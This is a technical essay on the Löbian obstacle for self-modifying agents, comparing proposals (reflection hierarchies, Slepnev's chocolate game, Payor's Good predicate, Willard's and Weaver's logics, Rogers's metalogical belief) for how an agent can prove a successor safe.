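A chain of sound theories in which each proves the next one sound would be better. A program has to be able to list the theories, or no agent could write its successor's code. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from a result that rules out such a chain, even if soundness is weakened to 2-consistency, which is still stronger than consistency. A 2-consistent theory proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that every y passes a given check". If the theories are strong enough and a program can list them, they cannot all be 2-consistent while each proves the 2-consistency of the next.

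If a theory trusts the next one on every formula, it proves that the next one is 2-consistent, so the result covers any repair of Herreshoff's chain that keeps this full trust. At least one theory in any such chain must be unsound. In fact, all of them must be, because each contains the theories after it, so a sound theory would begin a chain of only sound ones. Łełyk and Walsh investigate whether more complex sequences can avoid this limit, including ones that a program could compute only with the answers to the halting problem, which an agent doesn't have.

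Later work therefore had reason to settle for proofs of consistency. *a simple model of the loebstacle* associates a paper on Vingean reflection with a descending chain of systems, in which each can prove the next one consistent. The agents in its own model all use PA, so they need another way to trust each other.

Both Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's chains also require an agent to keep track of its number. An agent using H(5) can trust a machine that uses H(8), since H(5) trusts H(6), which contains H(8), but the machine cannot trust the agent. Two machines with the same number cannot use each other's lemmas without proving them again. An agent can build a successor from its own blueprint only if it first raises the number in the blueprint by at least one.

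## Changing what must be proved about a successor

An agent can also share one theory with all its successors and change the sentence it must prove before it acts. The agent must be able to prove the new sentence about a successor with the same theory and the same test, and the sentence must still exclude harmful successors.

### Two tests that fail

Let G(b) be the sentence that act b has good results. An agent that requires a proof of G(b) can establish □G(b) for anything that a similar successor will do, but it cannot get from there to G(b). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper considers building the missing step into the sentence itself. For each act b, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence A(b) that amounts to "this act is good, or this sentence is provable":

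A(b) ↔ (G(b) or □A(b))

The agent performs b once it has proved A(b). Trusting a successor is now easy, because the successor performs b only if □A(b) holds, and A(b) follows from □A(b) by definition. But the theory therefore proves □A(b) → A(b), so by Löb's theorem it proves A(b) for every act b, including opening a valve that floods the building. If the theory can prove that b is bad, A(b) is equivalent to □A(b), so it is a Henkin sentence, one that asserts its own provability.

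The paper's other failed test lets the agent act on a proof of any formula in the series G(b), □G(b), □□G(b) and so on. Someone who believes the theory is sound can remove the boxes one at a time and conclude that every permitted act is good.

If a successor may use at most three boxes, its parent can prove □□□□G(b) for whatever the successor does, so the parent needs a test that allows four. The limit falls by one with each successor, like the levels of the AI(n). Without a limit, the parent knows only that the successor's proof will have some number of boxes. The parent's own test requires a specific number, which the parent cannot derive from a general description of the successor.

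The agent could act on a proof of the weaker sentence S(b), "for some n, G(b) with n boxes in front is true". The successor then acts only if □S(b) holds, and the parent must derive S(b) from this. If b is harmful and the theory is sound, S(b) is false, so the theory does not prove it. By Löb's theorem, the theory cannot prove □S(b) → S(b) either.

### One more box for each round

In the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Giles proposed quasi-safe programs, which avoid this problem because the number of boxes in front of the claim that the program does not self-destruct depends on the time step. There are none at time 0, one at time 1, and so on. Fallenstein replied that the idea sounded as if it could work and asked for the details.

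Counting each round as a time step supplies them for Quirrell's game. Let M be a program that searches, up to some limit, for a PA proof that the program it is offered is quasi-safe. If M finds a proof, it doubles down on that program, and otherwise it takes its winnings. Quirrell offers programs from a fixed list that begins with q.

1. M does not self-destruct in round 0, since its code contains no such instruction.
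2. If M rejects q, the game ends. PA can confirm this by running M, so all the later conditions hold.
3. If M accepts q, then PA proves that q is quasi-safe. In particular, for every n, PA proves the sentence "q's line does not self-destruct n rounds after q takes control" with n boxes in front.
4. That proof adds one box, which makes n+1 boxes for round n+1 of M's game. This is the number that the definition requires.

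PA can carry out this argument for every list of offers, so it proves that M is quasi-safe. If M's search limit is large enough, M accepts itself. The argument never has to infer a statement from the fact that it is provable.

It matters that we fix the offers before adding the boxes. Suppose the condition for round 1 were instead "PA proves that, whatever Quirrell offers, M's successor does not self-destruct". A general proof would then have to show that M never accepts the program that always self-destructs. PA refutes the claim that this program is quasi-safe, so showing that PA never also proves that claim would amount to proving PA consistent.

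### Slepnev's chocolate game

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2017) simplifies the setting further. A program X is either asked whether it would like some chocolate, or shown the source code of another program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program those programs accept says yes, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. The programs can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence, so their proof search has no limit.

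Three simple programs win. All of them say yes to chocolate, and they differ in which successors they accept:

- none;
- only exact copies of themselves, like AIQ;
- any program that PA proves to be a winner.

Slepnev thought the first rule was too restrictive and the second too sensitive to implementation details. A program with the third rule rejects itself for the same reason that AI(7) does.

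Slepnev compared these rules with strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players are programs that can read each other's source code, a program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself, or it might cooperate whenever PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two programs of the second kind cooperate even if their source code differs. Let C be the sentence that both cooperate. If PA proves C, then it proves that each program cooperates, so both cooperate and C is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves C. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources for finding proofs, and argues that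 cooperation of this kind is more robust than a test for identical programs.

In a companion post, *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), Slepnev explained why cooperation and self-modification might be connected. Whether an agent is cooperating with another agent or choosing a successor, it needs the other's actions to serve its own goals, but it can't fully work out a program as complex as itself. Slepnev inferred that any good theory of cooperation between AIs would also be a theory of stable self-modification, so self-modification would not be a special case of maximising utility. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that an agent should judge changes to itself by the same standard as its other actions. A commenter pointed out that an agent knows the goals of a successor it builds, whereas a stranger can present false source code. The chocolate game leaves out this difference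 because its source code is always genuine.

### A rule that accepts every program

In Slepnev's first and most direct application of the idea, X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, since the implication is trivial, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner, but it also accepts every loser.

To see why, let B be the program that always refuses chocolate, and let I be the sentence "if X is a winner, then B is a winner".

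1. Suppose PA proves I. Then X accepts B, by its rule.
2. A winner accepts only winners. So if X accepts B and X is a winner, B is a winner too, which means that I is true.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it proves □I → I.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I, and X accepts B.

PA has not proved anything false here. The statement I is true because X is a loser, and X is a loser because it accepts B. The argument doesn't depend on any property of B, so it works for any program. The sentence A(b) had the same fault, since proving it was enough to make it true.

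The commenter who noticed that AI_Q2 accepts AIQ had proposed almost the same rule in 2012. Their player for Quirrell's game searches for PA proofs, up to length N, that its own safety implies the safety of the program on offer. The commenter soon withdrew the proposal, having found no way to prove that the player was safe. The limit N probably doesn't help, since Critch's result suggests that the Löbian argument still works once N is large enough.

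### Counting the steps before a loss

Under Slepnev's repaired rule, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. More precisely, PA must prove that, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then neither can Y.

A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. One commenter took these to be steps of computation. On that reading, a program could run X to the end and then refuse chocolate, so it would always take longer to lose than X. Slepnev replied that the number of steps is just the number of programs in the chain.

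From here on, X is the program with the repaired rule. An induction on n proves that it is a winner:

1. X says yes to chocolate, so it cannot lose within one step.
2. Suppose X cannot lose within n steps, and let Y be a program it accepts. PA proves that if X cannot lose within n steps, neither can Y. Since PA is sound, this is true, so Y cannot lose within n steps.
3. This holds for every program that X accepts, so X cannot lose within n+1 steps.

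The Löbian argument that made the first rule accept B now fails. Let J be the sentence "for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then B cannot lose within n steps". To use Löb's theorem, we would have to derive J from the assumption that X accepts B. Under that assumption, the cases of J are as follows:

| n | X cannot lose within n steps | B cannot lose within n steps | The implication in J |
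|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 or more | false | false | true |

Accepting B makes X lose, but only at the second step. At n = 1, X has said yes and B has refused, so J is false whatever X accepts. PA can check this, so it refutes J.

More generally, if X accepts Y and X cannot lose within n+1 steps, then Y cannot lose within n steps. The repaired rule requires the same n for both programs, so acceptance always guarantees one step fewer than the rule requires. The first rule had no step count, so the argument could become circular.

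PA cannot refute every loser in this way. Suppose B₂ says yes to chocolate and accepts only B, so that it loses in two steps. X would accept B₂ only if PA proved that X can lose within two steps. X cannot lose within two steps, and PA is sound, so PA does not prove this and X rejects B₂. But PA cannot prove that X is safe for two steps either, because X's safety for two steps implies that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

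The proof that X wins therefore assumes from outside that PA is sound, and consistency would not be enough. Suppose X used PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the consistent but unsound theory that defeats AI_Q2. That theory proves that X accepts B and loses within two steps. Y would then satisfy the rule just by saying yes to chocolate, so X would accept B₂, which would accept B.

### Which successors the repaired rule accepts

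X trivially accepts itself, so a better test is whether it accepts a differently written version of itself that quines its own code. Suppose PA proves that the two versions can lose in exactly the same numbers of steps. Then, for any Y, PA proves one version's condition on Y exactly when it proves the other's, so the two versions accept the same programs and can in fact lose in the same numbers of steps. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the two versions match in this way, and X accepts the new one.

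X also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner, but it rejects a version of itself that uses ZFC. To accept that version, PA would have to prove that if X cannot lose within two steps, neither can the ZFC version. The ZFC version would accept B if ZFC were inconsistent, so PA would have to prove that if X cannot lose within two steps, ZFC is consistent. But ZFC proves that X is a winner, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency. The line of successors is limited to PA, much as AI_Q2's line is limited to the theories PA(n).

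Wei Dai emailed Slepnev a different repair. Dai's program, here called V, answers yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y also answers yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that V accepts. This is AI_Q2 with plain PA and no search limit. Slepnev reported finding a program that X accepts and V rejects, but left it for readers to work out.

One can construct such a program, R, from a variant of the earlier program D. Let D say yes to chocolate only if the oracle reports that PA does not prove 0 = 1, and let D accept no successors. Let R say yes to chocolate and accept only D. If PA were inconsistent, R would lose in two steps, and so would X, because X would accept B. PA can prove this, so it proves that R cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X therefore accepts R. V accepts R only if PA proves that V accepts D. Since PA is sound, V would then accept D, which requires PA to prove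 its own consistency. PA cannot do this, so V rejects R.

X rejects D when given D directly, because PA would have to prove its own consistency to show that D outputs yes. So X accepts a program that will hand control to D but will not hand control to D itself. AI_PPT likewise accepts E but rejects D₁, which E would accept. Slepnev was unsure whether the repaired rule was related to parametric polymorphism. The two approaches are alike in this respect, but AI_PPT proves its successor safe for K steps, whereas X proves only that its successor will not fail before X does.

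### Requiring a proof that proofs will exist

James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returned to the chocolate game with a different test. In Payor's version, the players are "bots" that use a theory T and whose answers depend on whether certain sentences are true. A bot that accepts proven winners cannot accept itself. According to Payor, this is because it needs a proof of some fixed length that all later proofs, of any length, are trustworthy. Payor therefore requires only a proof that whenever a new successor appears, a proof that it is safe will exist at that time.

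The new test uses a property, here written Good:

Good(X) ↔ (X says yes to chocolate, and □Good(Y) for every Y that X accepts)

The definition refers to itself, but only inside a box, so the diagonal lemma provides it. Payor's new bot, here called N, says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if T proves Good(Y). T can prove Good(N) in a few lines:

1. N says yes to chocolate by construction.
2. By its rule, N accepts Y exactly when □Good(Y).
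3. The remaining condition is therefore "for every Y, if □Good(Y), then □Good(Y)", which is trivial.

So N accepts itself. The failed sentence A(b) also contained a statement of its own provability, but as an alternative to being good. Payor's definition makes that statement an additional requirement, so a bot that refuses chocolate is not Good, and T can prove this.

Payor credited the idea to a comment Giles had made thirteen years earlier. It is very close to Wei Dai's repair. Suppose T is PA, and say that a program is "within V" if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that V accepts. V accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is within V. So being within V satisfies the equation that defines Good: Y is within V exactly when Y says yes to chocolate and, for every Z that Y accepts, PA proves that Z is within V.

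A commenter on Payor's post worried that such an equation has infinitely many solutions, so that N would trust exact copies of itself but usually not variants that used other solutions, which would make the proposal similar to quining. The commenter later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent. If T proves that two solutions agree, then the boxed parts of their definitions agree, and so the solutions agree. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the solutions agree. V and N therefore accept the same programs. Payor had asked whether the change was a hack that achieved some class of quining or something closer to the spirit of tiling. The change does exactly what a quining rule does, at least in the chocolate game.

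### Safe successors that the new test rejects

Payor sketched a proof that N accepts every program that T proves to be a winner, including the old bot. Suppose T proves that X is a winner. Then T can also prove that every program X accepts is provably a winner. If we assume that T proves the general claim, these programs are provably Good, and therefore so is X. Löb's theorem then lets us drop the assumption.

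Payor's sketch leaves out a condition the argument needs, which is that whenever X accepts Y, T can prove that it does. This holds if X accepts Y after finding a proof or completing a computation, but it can fail if X accepts Y because the oracle reports that no proof exists. For example, suppose T is PA, and R′ says yes to chocolate and accepts only D, and only if the oracle reports that PA does not prove 0 = 1. PA proves that R′ is a winner, because R′ accepts D only in the case where D says yes. But if PA is consistent, R′ does accept D, and Good(R′) then requires PA to prove that D says yes, meaning that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot then prove this, so N rejects R′. If the game includes programs like R′, N also rejects the old bot, because the old bot accepts R′.

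Payor gave another example of a safe successor that N rejects. Let N₂ accept Y if T proves that T proves Good(Y). If T is sound, N₂ accepts the same programs as N. For N to accept N₂, however, T would have to prove □□Good(Y) → □Good(Y) for every Y. For a bot that refuses chocolate, this reduces to □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove its own inconsistency. The extra boxes cause the same difficulty as in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's failed test.

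Slepnev's repaired rule does better with the corresponding program. Suppose X₂ says yes to chocolate, and accepts a program Y if PA proves that PA proves X's condition on Y. For each such Y, let H be a program that accepts no successors and says yes to chocolate only if the oracle confirms that PA proves X's condition on Y. PA proves that H says yes, so X accepts H. If X cannot lose within two steps, H does say yes, so PA proves X's condition on Y, and X accepts Y too. So X₂ accepts only programs that X accepts, unless X can lose within two steps. PA can therefore prove that X₂ cannot lose in fewer steps than X, so X accepts X₂.

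With PA as the theory, the two rules compare as follows:

| Successor | Slepnev's repaired rule | Payor's rule, and Wei Dai's |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | accepts | accepts |
| B, which refuses chocolate | rejects | rejects |
| R, which accepts only D | accepts | rejects |
| R′, which accepts D only if PA is consistent | accepts | rejects |
| Version that requires a proof that a proof exists | accepts | rejects |
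| Version that uses ZFC | rejects | rejects |

### Whether provable safety amounts to safety

If T is sound, every Good program is a winner. A Good program accepts chocolate, and it accepts only programs that T proves are Good. Since T is sound, those programs are Good, so they accept chocolate too, and the same argument applies to every later program in the chain.

T cannot carry out this argument about N. If T proved that N is a winner, it would prove that N never accepts B. But N would accept B if T were inconsistent, so T would have proved its own consistency. T proves that N is Good but not that N is a winner, so it cannot infer that N is safe from a guarantee that safety proofs will exist.

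When N accepts Y, it has proved that Y says yes to chocolate. For any program Z that Y might later accept, N has proved only that T will prove that Z says yes. If Y does accept Z, T's proof that Z says yes exists and Y can act on it. Each program's answer is therefore proved directly just before the program takes control, but no program in the line ever proves that the whole line is safe. These proofs are only as reliable as T. If T were the consistent but unsound theory that made Slepnev's program accept B₂, every program that says yes to chocolate would be provably Good, and N would accept B₂ too.

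This is all the chocolate game requires for a designer who accepts that T is sound. An agent that had to weigh a successor's benefits against its drawbacks would also need the premise that the successor's line will keep saying yes, and a proof that later proofs will exist does not give it that premise.

Payor called the result brittle and specific to the problem. The extra box does no harm in the definition of Good because the successor is about to search for a proof anyway. Payor doubted that the technique would work in less orderly settings. A commenter asked whether it would help to accept a high probability of safety instead of a proof, with the permitted risk shrinking each generation so that the total stayed small. Payor replied that one would still need a reason to trust the probabilities, and expected that anything achieved with them could also be achieved in logic. Payor thought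 that the Löbian difficulties come from formal systems that do not properly account for self-knowledge, and that it would be better to change the foundations.

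## Weakening the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer applies

Löb's theorem holds for any theory that meets the premises of its proof, so an agent might also escape it by reasoning in a logic that lacks one of them. The twelve-line proof given earlier uses the following:

- Self-reference, which provides the sentence S.
- The three conditions on the box. P1 turns a proof of A into a proof of □A, P2 lets the theory join two proofs into one, and P3 is P1 carried out inside the theory.
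- The ordinary rules for "if … then". They let a proof use an assumption more than once, as line 7 does with □S.
- The soundness axiom □C → C, which enters at line 8.

The proof of Löb's theorem does not use the rule that a contradiction implies every sentence. Paraconsistent logics drop that rule so that one contradiction does not let a reasoner prove everything, but this change alone does not block the proof. None of the proof's twelve lines contains a contradiction, and with "this valve is safe" as C, the proof derives that sentence directly. A paraconsistent agent with the full soundness schema would still prove every action safe, unless its logic also restricted the rules for "if … then", for example by letting a proof use each assumption only once.

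### Arithmetic that does not know the numbers go on

According to P2 and P3, a further, usually longer proof exists. Arithmetic codes proofs as numbers, so a theory can prove P2 and P3 only if it can prove that large enough numbers exist. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) studies theories that cannot prove this.

An operation is total if it always gives a result. PA proves that successor ("plus one"), addition and multiplication are total. Willard's theories instead use subtraction, division and five other operations, none of which ever gives a result larger than its largest input. The theories can still express 2 + 3 = 5 as 5 − 3 = 2, but none proves that every two numbers have a product. Two of the three theories prove that every two numbers have a sum, while the third does not even prove that every number has a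 successor.

A theory can assert its own consistency with an axiom stating that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the other axioms together with this one. Adding such an axiom to PA produces an inconsistent theory, by Gödel's theorem, but Willard's theories contain one and are consistent. For any consistent extension of PA, some version of Willard's theory also proves all of that extension's Π₁ theorems (those stating that every number passes some mechanical check), rewritten in terms of subtraction and division.

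These theories still cannot have the full soundness schema, because Willard proved a variant of Löb's theorem that rules it out for Π₁ sentences even in a theory that does not prove successor total. They do have a "tangibility reflection principle". Under this principle, if the theory proves a sentence, then the sentence is true when each "for all numbers" in it covers only the numbers up to x, for any tangible number x. A number is tangible if a sufficiently larger number exists, and Willard gives three definitions of "sufficiently".

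Suppose the valve controller's goal is that the valve is safe at every time t, and its successor uses the same theory and acts only if it has proved that the valve will be safe at every t. The controller can conclude only that the valve will be safe at every tangible time. If "tangible" means "less than half of some number", and the numbers ended at N, this would cover the times below N/2. If the successor then hands control to a third machine on the same terms, the controller can rely on the successor's conclusion about that machine only over half the range again, which covers the times below N/4. The first controller can trust each later agent's conclusions only for a smaller range of numbers.

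The table shows how fast the range shrinks under each definition if the largest number were 2⁶⁴.

| x is tangible if, for some number v, | Range after five handovers | Operation that would make every x tangible |
|---|---|---|
| x < v − 1 | up to 2⁶⁴ − 10 | successor |
| x < v/2 | below 2⁵⁹ | addition |
| x < √v | below 4 | multiplication |

The numbers do not end, so every number is tangible and the controller's successors are as reliable as it would like. But the controller cannot prove this, because if its theory proved that every number is tangible, the restricted principle would become the full soundness schema, which Willard's variant of Löb's theorem rules out. Each version therefore lacks the operation that would make up for the loss. The version with square roots can prove that addition is total, but it would need to prove the same of multiplication.

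The restriction applies only to "for all" statements about unlimited ranges, so some goals are unaffected. The controller can fully trust a proof that the valve will open at some time, or that it will stay shut for the next thousand steps. Agents in Fallenstein's chain S(n), by contrast, can trust a proof that something will never happen, but not a proof that it eventually will. However, Willard states the principle for one sentence at a time, and an agent approving a successor needs a general claim about everything the successor might do.

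These theories severely limit an agent that has to plan. Robert Solovay showed that a theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency with respect to ordinary proofs if it also proves that every number has a successor. An agent that numbers the moments of time and uses a theory that does prove this consistency could not prove that each moment has a next one. The versions with addition avoid this problem, but they prove their consistency only with respect to "cut-free" proofs, which cannot use lemmas and can be enormously longer than ordinary ones. In a later overview, *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), Willard describes such systems as "unusual boundary-case exceptions" to Gödel's theorem.

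Willard, who was not trying to build self-modifying agents, asks in the 2001 paper how people find the motivation to prove theorems if no conventional theory can assume its own consistency. His partial answer is that a thinking being may assume that whatever it proves holds for all numbers of reasonable size.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, keeps arithmetic at full strength and changes what the agent concludes from a proof. An agent that learns that A is provable does not conclude that A is true. It concludes that A is assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Assertibility is a new primitive symbol, written here as W(A) to keep it apart from □A. Its axioms are:

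- W(A and B) holds exactly when W(A) and W(B) both hold, and W(A or B) exactly when at least one of them does.
- "A(n) for every n" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.
- If A(n) is assertible for some n, then "there is an n such that A(n)" is assertible.
- If W(A → B) and W(A), then W(B).
- If A, then W(A). Weaver calls this "capture".

The list leaves out the converse of capture, W(A) → A, which Weaver calls "release". Weaver considers release circular, because accepting it would mean accepting all proofs as valid at once, including proofs that rely on release. The logic is also intuitionistic, so it does not assume "A or not A" for every A. Two supposed proofs might each depend on the other being valid, and then there may be no definite answer as to whether either is valid.

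Weaver adds these axioms to any theory S that extends PA, along with a "jump axiom" stating that all the other axioms are assertible. The enlarged system can then prove that each of its own theorems is assertible:

1. All the axioms except the jump axiom are assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is assertible, by capture.
3. If the premises of a deduction are assertible, so is its conclusion, by the axioms for "if … then" and "every".
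4. By induction on the length of the proof, every theorem is assertible.

Replacing "assertible" with "true" would turn this into the claim that Löb's theorem forbids. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It can show that, for each n, it proves "n does not code a contradiction in this system". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and so is the general statement that no n codes a contradiction.

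These results are weaker than they sound. The axioms remain true if we interpret W as holding of every sentence, so the system cannot prove that any sentence fails to be assertible, not even 0 = 1. We have reason to take W seriously because Weaver proves, from outside the system, that if S is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, "assertibly assertible", or any further iteration of this. Assuming only that S is consistent is not enough, because if S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is provable and therefore assertible.

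Self-reference causes no contradiction either. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible", a version of the liar sentence. If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. So L is false, and by capture "not L" is assertible. In classical logic, the falsity of L would also imply that L is assertible, but in intuitionistic logic it implies only the weaker claim that L cannot fail to be assertible, and the argument stops there. Adding release would restore the paradox, because the falsity of L would then imply that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L.

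Weaver's "box rule" says that if a proof of A permits an action, so does a proof of W(A), the statement that A is assertible. Suppose a machine in the next room uses the same system and displays the lemma "the valve is safe". The agent infers that the lemma is provable, hence assertible, and may open the valve. It can also act on Goodstein's theorem, because it can prove that PA proves each case, which makes the general statement assertible. The rule even covers an agent that has proved only "the valve is safe, or I can prove that the valve is safe". Both possibilities imply that the valve's safety is assertible, though the agent might be unable to establish either one without W.

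But the agent still can't infer that the valve is safe. Its designer, who believes S is sound, has built the trust the agent lacks into its rule for acting. This works when the agent receives a single conclusion and acts on it itself. Approving a successor is harder, as Weaver acknowledges, because the agent must approve in advance every judgement the successor might act on. If the successor follows the box rule, it may act after proving that a move's good results are assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on. The agent then cannot approve it, for the same reason that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's test failed when it allowed any number of provability boxes.

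One solution Weaver suggests is to allow the second agent "only to think, not to act". For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. The valve controller could replace its proof search with a faster one, and then replace that, as long as each version only reports theorems. The part that receives the reports and moves the valve would stay as the designer wrote it. The agent could then keep improving how it finds proofs indefinitely, but could never improve how it turns them into actions. A second controller at a distant pumping station would also have to consult the original before acting.

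Weaver's solution for successors that do act uses an infinite list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, where each is one more than the next. Agent i may make a move if it proves that the move makes "the goal is achieved" assertible with κᵢ layers of W. If agent 1 can show that agent 2 will make some move, that move will come with a proof that the goal is assertible with κ₂ layers. Agent 1 turns "provable" into one more layer, which gives κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, the number of layers it needs under its own rule.

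No ordinary numbers can satisfy all these equations, because κ₁ would have to be larger than every number, but any single proof uses only finitely many of them, so they never lead to a contradiction. Like Fallenstein's K, κ is an unspecified quantity that drops by one with each act of trust, although here it counts layers of justification rather than steps of safety. All the agents use the same theory and differ only in the rule for acting. Weaver assumed that the earlier theorems carry over to the system with the constants, and thought that any solution to the problem as posed would probably need some nonstandard element like this.

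### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Philosophers and game theorists often describe reasoners with logics of knowledge and belief rather than theories of arithmetic. In these logics, Know(A) and Bel(A) replace □A. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that the most popular of these logics become inconsistent once the agent can reason about sentences that refer to its own knowledge or beliefs, and that the remedy is to give up P3.

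In this setting P3 is called positive introspection, and it means that if an agent knows A, it also knows that it knows A. The logics normally include P1 and P2 as well, so adding self-referential sentences is enough to prove Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach argues that a model of human-like reasoners cannot ban such sentences, since people can discuss a sentence like "if I know that this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2".

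| Logic | Source of positive introspection | Principle that conflicts with Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| S5, for knowledge | follows from other axioms | whatever the agent knows is true |
| Hintikka's S4, for knowledge | an axiom | whatever the agent knows is true |
| KD45, for belief | an axiom | the agent believes no contradictions |
| Kraus and Lehmann's, for both | follows from other axioms | both of these |

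S5 contains negative introspection, the principle that an agent that does not know A knows that it does not know it. Positive introspection follows in three steps:

1. If the agent knows A, then it does not know "I don't know A", because that is false.
2. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know "I don't know A".
3. It also knows that if it did not know A, it would know "I don't know A". It can therefore infer that it knows A.

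S5 and S4 include the soundness schema, Know(A) → A, which means that whatever is known is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, including false ones. KD45 has no such axiom for belief, but it does have an axiom that the agent believes no contradictions. By Gödel's second theorem, which follows from Löb's, the agent then believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop both introspection principles. They keep the axioms that knowledge is true, that knowledge implies belief, and that beliefs are consistent. The stronger logic replaces introspection with the requirement that if an agent believes A, it does not believe that it doesn't know A. The weaker one requires only that if an agent believes A, it does not know that it doesn't know A. An agent in either logic cannot infer that it has a belief from having it, or that it lacks a belief from lacking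 it. Ahrenbach considered keeping introspection and dropping the axiom that knowledge is true, but thought this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy.

The repair fails for knowledge because a simpler paradox still arises without P3. Let U be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know U".

1. Suppose the agent knows U. Then U is true, so the agent does not know U. The supposition is therefore false.
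2. So the agent does not know U, which means that U is true. The logic has now proved U.
3. By P1, the agent knows U, which contradicts step 2.

Logicians call this the knower paradox. It needs only self-reference, P1 and the principle that whatever is known is true, all of which an agent in Ahrenbach's logics is supposed to have. To show that Löb's theorem fails for belief, Ahrenbach describes a possible-worlds model. But the model contains no self-referential sentences, and a model of the same shape satisfies all the axioms of KD45, so it can't show that the new logics are safer than the old ones.

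The part of the new logics that deals with belief avoids the knower paradox because it doesn't assume that beliefs are true. But an agent needs that assumption to approve a successor. Suppose the valve's new controller will open the valve only when it believes that doing so is safe. To approve the new controller, the old one must infer "this is safe" from "it believes this is safe". Only the knowledge axiom allows that inference, and that axiom leads to the contradiction.

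An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA can't drop P3, because PA proves □A → □□A as a fact about numbers, whether or not anyone adopts it as a principle of introspection. To avoid P3, the agent would have to use a much weaker arithmetic, as in Willard's theories, or its beliefs would have to be something other than what it can prove.

### Trust as a belief outside the logic

Morgan Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, proposes keeping the logic as it is and basing the agent's trust on something else. Rogers observes that the obstacle applies to an agent's own reasoning as much as to a successor's. An agent that uses a logic L cannot prove in L that its conclusions apply to its surroundings, because that depends on how the symbols of L correspond to things in the world, and L does not contain that correspondence. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling can reason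 flawlessly from those rules and still be wrong about what its opponent can do.

Rogers compares this with Hume's problem of induction, which is that no purely logical argument justifies our expectations about the consequences of our actions. People reason and act anyway. According to Rogers, any agent that does so must hold a "metalogical" belief that its logic is sound, but should not add this belief to L as an axiom. An agent with this belief has as much reason to accept another machine's L-proof as its own. Rogers concludes that this "immediately dissolves" the obstacle.

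A commenter replied that this only produces a new system, L′, which is L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that, like itself, use L′. If L is PA, then L′ is PA(1), and the agent is in the position of AI(1), which approves AI(0) but not a copy of itself. A belief that also asserted its own soundness, "L is sound together with this very belief", would give the agent the trust it lacks, but for a logic as strong as PA it would lead to a contradiction by Löb's theorem.

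Rogers answered that the successor does not need the additional belief. It only has to produce valid proofs in L, which the first agent can trust whatever else the successor believes. This is correct for a successor that reports theorems, and the result is much like Weaver's agent that thinks but does not act. The commenter saw two possibilities for a successor that takes over completely. If the first agent uses its belief in L's soundness when it decides to hand over control, but its successor may use only L, then the successor is weaker and cannot approve another like itself. If the first agent, too, may act only on proofs in L, it cannot approve the successor.

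The two also disagreed about what trust is. Rogers held that any definition on which an agent fails to trust itself is a bad one. For the commenter, trusting a successor means being willing to leave critical tasks to it, and an agent unwilling to do this has a faulty design, however trust is defined. The commenter asked several times for the design of an agent that would behave differently from those in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. Rogers said that only what we require the agent to prove would change, not its reasoning.

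The commenter's argument is stronger, because calling a premise a belief rather than an axiom does not remove the difficulty. A belief that never affects what the agent does cannot help it choose a successor. If the belief does affect its choices, it works as a premise, and the agent has to ask whether a successor with the same premise is reliable. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the difficulty arises even for a mind whose beliefs no program could list, because such a mind cannot consistently believe that its beliefs are consistent if it is aware of what it believes.

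Rogers's post also suggests changing the agent's reasoning itself. The agent could start out less than certain of soundness and adjust that belief with experience. If its conclusions turned out to be wrong, it could revise its logic, its interpretation of the symbols, or its confidence in the results. It would act on degrees of belief and no longer need a proof that its successor is safe.

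## Replacing proof with probability

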